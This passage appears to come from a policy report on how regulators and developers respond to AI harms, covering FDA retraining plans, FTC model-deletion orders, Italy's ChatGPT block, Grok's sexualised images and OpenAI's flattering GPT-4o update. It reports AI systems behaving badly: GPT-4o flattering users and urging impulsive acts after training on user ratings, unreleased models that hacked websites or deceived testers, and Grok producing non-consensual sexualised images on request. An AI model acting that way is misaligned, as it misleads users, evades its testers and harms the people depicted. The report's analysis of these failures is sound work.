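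The researchers propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes to a model's training data and conditions of use, and check how it performs on different groups. This would produce the comparisons that individual reports lack, though the researchers concede that a population can change without the manufacturer knowing. Hospitals would also have to share the later diagnoses that would reveal a decline in the model's performance. Proposals to copy adverse-event reporting for general-purpose AI face the same difficulty whenever the harm is a difference in rates.

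Outsiders often lack even a baseline for comparison. Only 26 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had public summaries that gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the data, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

### Advance approval for retraining

A device maker that discovers such a weakness may want to retrain its model, but it normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The wait makes a thorough fix more expensive and gives the company a reason to leave an inferior model in use. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

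FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. In the first, the company describes the specific changes it intends to make. In the second, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. In the third, it assesses the risks of the changes and explains how it will limit them. The current version of the guidance (2025) keeps this structure.

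The FDA reviews the plan with the device. After that, the company can retrain the model and release new versions without asking again, as long as it stays within the plan. The guidance recommends test data that were not used in training and that generally come from several sites. If a retrained model misses its required scores and the company releases it anyway, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

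The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can write similar conditions into a rule. In June 2026 it published such a rule for the type of device that began with Caption Health's software, which estimates how well the heart pumps. Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires makers to describe their training data and to test the software on enough people from each important group to estimate how well it works for them. The label must list the changes made under the plan, with a version history and current performance. Before selling the device, a maker therefore has to look for the uneven performance that adverse-event reports miss.

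The weakness of these plans is that the company judges its own test results. The FDA approves the test in advance but does not have to see the results before each update goes out. It can inspect the company's records later, but that check is slower and happens only if the FDA chooses to do it.

### From field data to an update

Cognoa's Canvas Dx shows how field data could feed into a model. It helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to six years. A parent answers questions and uploads two home videos, trained analysts score the videos, and a clinician fills in another questionnaire. A machine-learning model then gives a positive, negative or indeterminate result.

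In the trial behind its 2021 authorisation, the software was usually right when it gave an answer, but it gave one for only 135 of 425 children. Cognoa adjusted the model's decision thresholds in 2023. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that this produced more definite answers without altering accuracy. *Digital Mental Health* summarises an analysis of 254 cases from ordinary use, in which 63% received a definite answer. Positive results were correct 92% of the time, up from 81% in the trial. Part of that rise may come from a higher rate of autism among the children rather than from the software, because a positive result is more likely to be right where autism is more common.

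In April 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that lets Cognoa use such real-world data to make three kinds of change:

- It can move the thresholds at which the model gives a positive or negative answer.
- It can retrain the model on new data, keeping the same inputs and overall design.
- It can add new behavioural features as inputs, as long as the existing questionnaires can capture them.

Each change has to go through performance tests set out in the plan, though the public summary does not give the scores required to pass. Cognoa has the field data and the permission to retrain Canvas Dx, but it does not appear to have published any update made under the plan, so there is no public evidence of retraining yet.

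Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, has already been updated. Its maker, IMVARIA, received authorisation in 2024 with a plan included. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

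Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original targets of identifying more than 30% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clearing more than 80% of people without it (specificity). It also had to show that it was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and cleared 191 of the 217 without it, compared with 188. Version 2 passed, but the improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

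IMVARIA staff co-wrote the study, and the company trained version 2 on the same development data as version 1. The upgrade was planned, so it does not show that the company learned from failures in the field. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so the update did not improve detection in the group that the software served worst. Testing both versions on the same 300 patients makes the comparison fairer, but a company that tested many candidate versions on them could pick one that happened to suit those patients.

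Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, only 28 included a plan that lets the maker update the model without a new submission. Some of these companies may have retrained their models without publishing a study, and the version histories on device labels would be the place to look for such updates. A plan permits retraining but does not require it. Under the FDA's guidance, a company that chooses not to make a planned change has not broken its plan, even if its own field data would justify the change.

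## Privacy and consumer regulators: model deletion orders and the Italian ChatGPT ban

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes used *model deletion orders*, which require a company to delete any model or algorithm it built from unlawfully obtained data. European privacy regulators can order a company to stop processing personal data. Italy's regulator used that power against ChatGPT in 2023, and the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. The regulator later fined OpenAI over much the same conduct, so we can compare how the company responded to a block and to a fine.

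### Three deletion orders

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to apply face recognition only for users who turned it on, but had activated it automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. According to the complaint, between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face recognition technology.

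The settlement became final in 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information. It had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement and file a compliance report a year later. The FTC can demand records and interview willing staff for 20 years, but the order does not require an outside expert to check that the models are gone. Everalbum paid nothing and, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*, would owe money only if it broke the order.

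The order also requires Everalbum to get users' express consent before using their biometric information to train or alter a face recognition model, except for products offered only outside the United States.

The second case concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for users as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies collected children's personal information without proper parental consent, and that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, but could still use the app until FTC staff contacted the companies.

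In March 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models built with it. They had 90 days to destroy the models and, like Everalbum, had to swear they had done so, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The order covers any such model without naming one, so the public can't tell how much the companies had to destroy, if anything.

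Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, partly because many images in its database were poor quality. Because of these errors, employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. Rite Aid had not asked its suppliers how accurate the technology was before using it, and did not track the false matches afterwards.

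The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to instruct the third parties. Rite Aid's chief executive must certify compliance every year. The FTC announced no payment, and the company was already in bankruptcy.

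Of the three violations, Rite Aid's is the closest to a chatbot giving harmful answers, because people suffered from the system's mistakes. Deletion was a poor remedy for those mistakes because it covered algorithms developed from Rite Aid's images. A supplier's model trained only on other pictures would not have to be deleted and would have the same error rate as before. The ban did more to protect customers, as did a requirement to stop using any similar system whose risks Rite Aid could not control.

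### What deletion takes away

Earlier privacy settlements usually let companies keep what they had built. JD Supra reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order a "course correction". It contrasts the order with the FTC's action against Google and YouTube over children's data, which did not require either company to give up any technology.

In Becker's terms, a fine subtracts *f* from the offender's gain, *Y*, whereas deletion removes part of *Y* itself. Suppose a company builds a model worth $20 million from photos it had no right to use. A $1.5 million fine would still leave it $18.5 million ahead, but a deletion order would take away the model and waste the money spent on training it. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the model's value, because the company loses all of it.

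Deletion is especially useful to the FTC because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. WW paid a penalty because the children's privacy law allows one. In April 2021 the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from recovering consumers' money in court under a provision it had long used for that purpose.

However, a deletion order can remove only the value a model still has when the order is issued. By 2021 Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision and, according to the law firm Weil, said that its current face recognition model used no data from the Ever app. If that is right, the order destroyed only models the company had already replaced. The company kept any revenue those models had earned and whatever its engineers had learned by building them.

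### Why large models are harder to delete

Everalbum's models had one purpose and few data sources. A general-purpose language model has far more sources, and under the "in whole or in part" wording, a single unlawful one would require deleting the entire model. If a model cost $300 million to train and 0.1% of its data was unlawful, the developer would lose the full $300 million investment over data that accounted for about $300,000 of it. Customers would also lose the products they had built on the model.

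A sanction that severe might deter companies from using unlawful data, but a regulator may hesitate to impose it, and a large developer could afford years of appeals. During that time, the company would keep earning money from the model unless a court or regulator stopped it. By the end, it might have moved on to a newer model, as Paravision said it had.

The order would also have to define which later models it covers. A successor trained on an older model's outputs, as OpenAI's goblin-prone models were, could benefit from unlawful data without being trained on it directly. And if the developer has published a model's weights, deleting its own copy does not remove the copies others have downloaded.

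### Removing data without retraining

A less destructive order could require the company to remove only the influence of the unlawful data, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. Ideally, the model would then behave like one retrained from scratch without the data. Most methods for language models approximate this by briefly training the model further to make the unwanted text less likely, mixing in ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

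*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) suggests that these methods often hide information instead of removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took models that had apparently forgotten certain material and stored their weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before this compression and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of the change.

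Further training can also bring the material back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues trained unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related text. After training on general information about Harry Potter, a model reproduced passages from the novels that unlearning was supposed to have removed. A developer that keeps updating a model could therefore restore unlawful data accidentally, much as ordinary training weakened the refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*.

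Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a more durable method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They suppressed an unwanted ability in one model, then partly scrambled a copy's weights and trained it to imitate the suppressed model. The copy learned the visible behaviour but little of the hidden ability. At its best, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing, a modest saving for a company hoping to avoid retraining. They tested it on removing broad abilities such as arithmetic from small models, not one person's records from a commercial model.

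A regulator that orders unlearning would have to decide what the company must prove. Reliably blocking the output might be enough if the aim is to stop a model from disclosing someone's medical history. But a block wouldn't achieve the aim of taking away the benefit of unlawful data, because the model would keep whatever general skill it gained from that data. Testing the model's answers can't establish how much of that skill remains.

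### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC can still seek deletion orders, but it does not appear to have announced one against an AI model in 2026. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service, but that case did not concern unlawful training data. The agency has also become more reluctant to restrict some AI products. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

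The FTC has since taken a tougher line on safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency began investigating the two companies in the summer of 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law. By then companies were disclosing incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. The subpoenas request documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

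*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that Anthropic expects the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes in model design. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and companies in that position disclose many risks that never materialise. Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence that the company will change a model, though it suggests that the company thinks the FTC could force it to.

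The FTC would first have to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, for example that a company advertised safeguards it knew were failing. A company can correct a false claim by changing the advertisement without changing the model. Deletion would not suit these incidents well, because a model that breaks into a website may have been trained entirely on lawful data. A settlement could do more if it required specific tests before release and gave the FTC access to the results.

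### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the breach from press reports. On 30 March it issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there.

The Garante's concerns went beyond the breach. It questioned whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, whether it told people enough about how it used their data, and whether it kept young children off the service. On 11 April it set out what OpenAI had to do for the ban to be lifted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had made several changes, which the Garante listed in an announcement that day:

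- It published a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and made its privacy policy available before people signed up.
- It asked returning users in Italy to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and asked new users for their date of birth.
- It gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their personal data in training.
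- It let people request the erasure of inaccurate information about them, but said that it was not yet technically possible to correct the inaccuracies.

Most of these changes affected what people saw on the website. The age check relied on users to tell the truth, and the notice explained OpenAI's practices without altering them. Only the objections could change training, by keeping some people's data out of later models. OpenAI did not announce that it had retrained or deleted its existing models, and its remark about inaccuracies suggests why. It could erase a record from a database or filter a name from ChatGPT's answers, but it had no reliable way to correct information in a model's weights.

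### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The authority accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach, having no system to verify users' ages, and not running a publicity campaign ordered in April 2023. It also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

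OpenAI sued, which automatically suspended the order to run the campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lacked the authority to make it.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that operates across several member states normally answers to one lead regulator, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, holding that such a change transfers any case not yet finally decided to the new lead regulator, so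 the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland.

The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not decide the other nine, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data or whether the fine was too large. The annulled decision had been the only final one of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). More than three years after the block, the case had still produced no binding answer to guide what OpenAI puts in its training data.

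### Why the block changed more than the fine

OpenAI made several changes within a month of the block, but it does not appear to have announced any change to ChatGPT's notices, age checks, opt-outs or training in response to the fine. It had little reason to make one while the case was in court, and after the annulment it owed nothing.

Lost revenue does not explain the difference. OpenAI complained that the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of somewhat more than €750,000. Four weeks of lost sales would have been trivial by comparison. OpenAI was probably more worried about the rest of Europe, where it hoped to grow. By mid-April 2023 European regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, and other countries might have followed Italy.

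The block also gave OpenAI a definite list of tasks to complete before ChatGPT could return. The publicity campaign was due on 15 May, more than two weeks after ChatGPT came back, and it was the task the Garante later accused OpenAI of not completing. OpenAI contested the accusation, and the court never resolved it. But a regulator that lifts a block before the company has finished its tasks loses much of its power to enforce the rest.

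The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the block came first, when OpenAI could still satisfy the regulator with simple changes, while the fine punished past conduct that OpenAI had partly corrected. If the courts had upheld the fine and the finding about training data, other developers would have had to take notice. The block also did less than its speed suggests, because the Garante asked mainly for changes that a company could make to a website in four weeks. If it had demanded that OpenAI retrain the model without unlawfully used data, OpenAI could not have complied by the end of April, and might have left Italy or challenged the order in court.

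The Rome judgment leaves national regulators in the EU freer to block a product than to fine its maker. The GDPR lets them take temporary measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's regulator leads the case. These measures can last up to three months, which is long enough to obtain new notices and age checks but probably too short for a developer to retrain a large model. Countries outside the EU face no such limit, and Indonesia and Malaysia were among those that later blocked the chatbot Grok. A lasting order to OpenAI about training data would normally have to come from the Irish regulator. The Garante had already sent that regulator its evidence on the violations it considered ongoing.

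## Grok's sexualised images: blocks, investigations and what xAI changed

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Britain and the European Union opened investigations the same month. The images spread on X, the social network xAI had bought in 2025. Because xAI owned both the model and the platform, a penalty on X would also cost the model's owner, whereas Tsoy's analysis assumes that separate firms own the two.

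### How the images spread

The sexualised images began in late December 2025 with an image-editing feature. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* explains that a user could prompt Grok under any photo on X to alter it realistically. Grok's account then posted the result as a public reply. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions.

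The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period. Vergnolle treats the 23,000 figure as a minimum, but it rests on about a hundred images in the sample, so the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised and did not examine the prompts, so its estimate does not show how many of the 3 million images were of real people who had not consented. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

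Outsiders could count these images because Grok posted them in public, whereas most chatbot conversations are private.

### What xAI changed

xAI's first change was to the access rules. On 9 January, four days after the British regulator Ofcom had asked X for an explanation, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. This cut the number of people who could make the images, and the remaining users had payment details on file, but a subscriber could still make the same picture. Grok's separate app and website remained open to everyone. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

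On 14 January X announced two further restrictions. Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This rule covered "all users, including paid subscribers", according to the announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. X would also use people's location to stop them generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that was illegal.

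| Date in 2026 | Change | What it followed | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only subscribers can generate images through Grok's account on X | Public outcry and Ofcom's questions of 5 January | Access rules |
| 14 January | Grok's account stops editing real people into revealing clothing | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, investigations in Britain and California | Probably a filter; xAI hasn't said |
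| 14 January | X blocks such images by location where they are illegal | The same events | Access rules |
| Late January | X promises more safeguards to three Asian governments | Their blocks | Mostly unknown |
| By 14 October | X hides age-restricted pornography from all unverified accounts | Ofcom's evidence of a gap | Access rules on X; no change to Grok |

The timing suggests that official pressure mattered, although several authorities applied it at once. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that X's restrictions came after the British inquiry and a similar one in California, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* credits pressure from European regulators. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which could have hurt the company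 far more than losing access to a single country. None of these authorities had imposed a fine over the images when xAI acted.

xAI does not appear to have announced any retraining. A retrained image model could have been a more durable fix, but developers pay for it in quality. In 2022 Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company loosened it in the next version after users complained about the results. A filter avoids that cost, but it has to work in every product that uses the model, and xAI's January announcement mainly concerned Grok on X.

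The location block's reach depended on each country's law. When X announced it, British law banned sharing intimate images without consent but not creating them. On 6 February it also became a crime to create such an image or ask for one, according to Ofcom (2026). If X applied its rule faithfully, Parliament changed what Grok would do in Britain without ordering xAI to change anything. The rule still allowed Grok to make the images in countries where no law banned them.

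### The terms on which three countries lifted their blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices demanding technical safeguards, and complained that the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok in mid-January.

The Philippines agreed to restore access in the week of 19 January after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools that worried officials. Malaysia restored it on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after X sent the government a letter listing steps to prevent misuse. Officials did so on the condition that they could reimpose the block if they found further violations.

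The blocks lasted between about one and three weeks, even less time than Italy's block on ChatGPT. The three governments quickly obtained promises, but none seems to have published a test showing that the new safeguards worked, and a company can make promises much faster than it can retrain a model. Indonesia's condition was the most useful because it kept the threat of a block in place, though it only works if someone keeps checking.

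### Whether Grok could still make the images

In the best-documented test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. They often told the chatbot that the person in the photo had not consented, was vulnerable, or would be humiliated by the result. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests from 14 to 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

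The share fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the rounds. The high rate in the second round matters more, because it came two weeks after X had announced its restrictions and after Malaysia had lifted its block. Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. The chatbot still made them when asked in private, as one would expect if xAI had restricted the most visible route and left the model unchanged.

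In October 2026, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* repeated the Reuters finding, but the tests were by then almost nine months old. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a study Ofcom planned for February and March 2026, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices controlled by the regulator. This design is stronger than a news investigation because Ofcom can demand X's internal records and compare them with what its own accounts could see. Ofcom does not appear to have published the results. Without them, or a repeat of the Reuters test, there is no good public evidence on how readily Grok makes such images at the end of 2026.

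### The British case

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and sent X legally binding demands for information the following week. It is examining X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. The Act covers Grok's images because users could share them on X.

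The same law barely covers Grok's separate app. If a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, and the user can't share the image with other users of the service, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then it only requires the service to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. It could still question the company about its social network.

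On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and xAI over how Grok was developed and deployed. Its questions include whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. Of the investigations described here, this one comes closest to the training data. A separate lawsuit alleges that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If that is true, it would be a reason to change the model and not just its filters.

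Ofcom narrowed the British case in the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that had not passed an age check could still see pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside its inquiry into the duties to protect children without making a finding. It noted that the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. The investigation into illegal content is still open. At the time of the update, Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any final decision, and it hoped to publish another update by the end of the year.

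If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but it says the legal bar is high and that it is unlikely to do this routinely because of the effect on free expression. Indonesia could block Grok within days partly because its government faced no comparable hurdle.

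### The European case and the earlier fine

On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform. X also had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing features that would critically affect those risks. An official told reporters that X's January measures had not convinced the Commission.

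Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. After studying the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, she concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X could argue that it is a separate service. The Commission had still not reached a decision when she published her analysis on 3 December 2026.

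A finding against X would concern how the company assessed and managed risk. It could push xAI to test image features before release, which would be a bigger change than adding another filter. But X could also technically comply by writing a better report.

The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X on 5 December 2025 is separate from this case and came before most of the images appeared. The Commission fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.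 X's promises to Ofcom in May 2026 are also separate. Digital Policy Alert lists them as covering illegal hate and terrorist content.

### Users' responsibility and free speech

In early January, X blamed the users who prompted Grok. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement does not contradict the campaign group's estimate, which also counted sexualised images of clothed children.

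Both users and xAI can reasonably be blamed for the images. Users chose the victims, and Britain now makes it a crime to request such an image. The law has long punished people who misuse image-editing software without punishing its makers, but Grok differs from that software because xAI's model generated the images and xAI's account published them. Rival chatbots refused similar requests, so a developer could prevent much of the harm without an unreasonable burden. Prosecuting users one at a time would also be slow when a single system can produce millions of images in under two weeks.

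Musk also said that Britain wanted to suppress free speech, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports. Blocking all of X would silence a great deal of lawful speech, which Ofcom implicitly acknowledges by being cautious about blocking. The objection is much weaker against a rule that stops one feature from undressing real people. Ofcom's answer, reprinted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, was that platforms can protect people in Britain without restricting what users elsewhere see, which is roughly what X's location block did.

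### The EU ban on the capability

The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026, and it took effect on 2 December as an addition to the AI Act. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

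The new ban lets an authority test a system with its own requests and act before there is a victim, whereas a law that punishes outcomes requires it to find illegal images and show who was responsible for them. The chance of a penalty under the ban therefore depends on how well the safeguards work. The ban also covers private use, where Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after X had curbed them on its public account.

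Under the ban, providers may sell a system that comes with adequate technical safeguards. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both can be implemented outside the model, so a company could comply without retraining the model to remove its ability to produce the banned images.

Much will depend on what counts as adequate. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests. An inspector who tries ten has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while one who tries 500 is almost certain to see one. If users made a million such requests, the filter would let through 10,000 images. Consent is even harder to handle because a model given only a photo and a prompt cannot tell whether the person agreed. The simplest way to comply is to refuse all sexualised edits of real people. The Commission is consulting on draft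 guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Enforcement has started slowly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten most popular nudification sites on the day the ban took effect and found nine still online. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million from the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban, but 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

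The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep such tools from spreading. Pressure on app stores and advertising could work against small sites whose operators are hard to find or fine. xAI is much easier to find and has a large European business to lose, so the ban is more likely to influence how it builds Grok than to close an anonymous site outside the EU.

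## ChatGPT in 2025: flattery, self-harm lawsuits and retraining

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, because users complained that it flattered them. No regulator had intervened. In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and in October it released a retrained default model that was meant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI both trains the model and sells the product, so the company that received the complaints and the lawsuit could also change the training.

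### How user ratings rewarded flattery

When OpenAI refines a model with reinforcement learning, it combines several scores for each answer and decides how much each one counts. OpenAI says the scores measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. For the April update to GPT-4o, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

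These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main score gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings count for 20% of the total score, the frank answer gets 0.66 and the flattering one 0.56. If they count for half, the frank answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.65, so training makes the model more flattering. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

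The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they may have caused the flattery. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison called that post "relatively thin" and much preferred the detailed account that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

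### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's behaviour test results generally looked good before the release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users.

The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to get good ratings.

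Experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the model's good scores. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### The withdrawal and the new release rules

Two days after the update reached all users, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. The company could respond this quickly partly because anyone could trigger the failure and post a screenshot of it.

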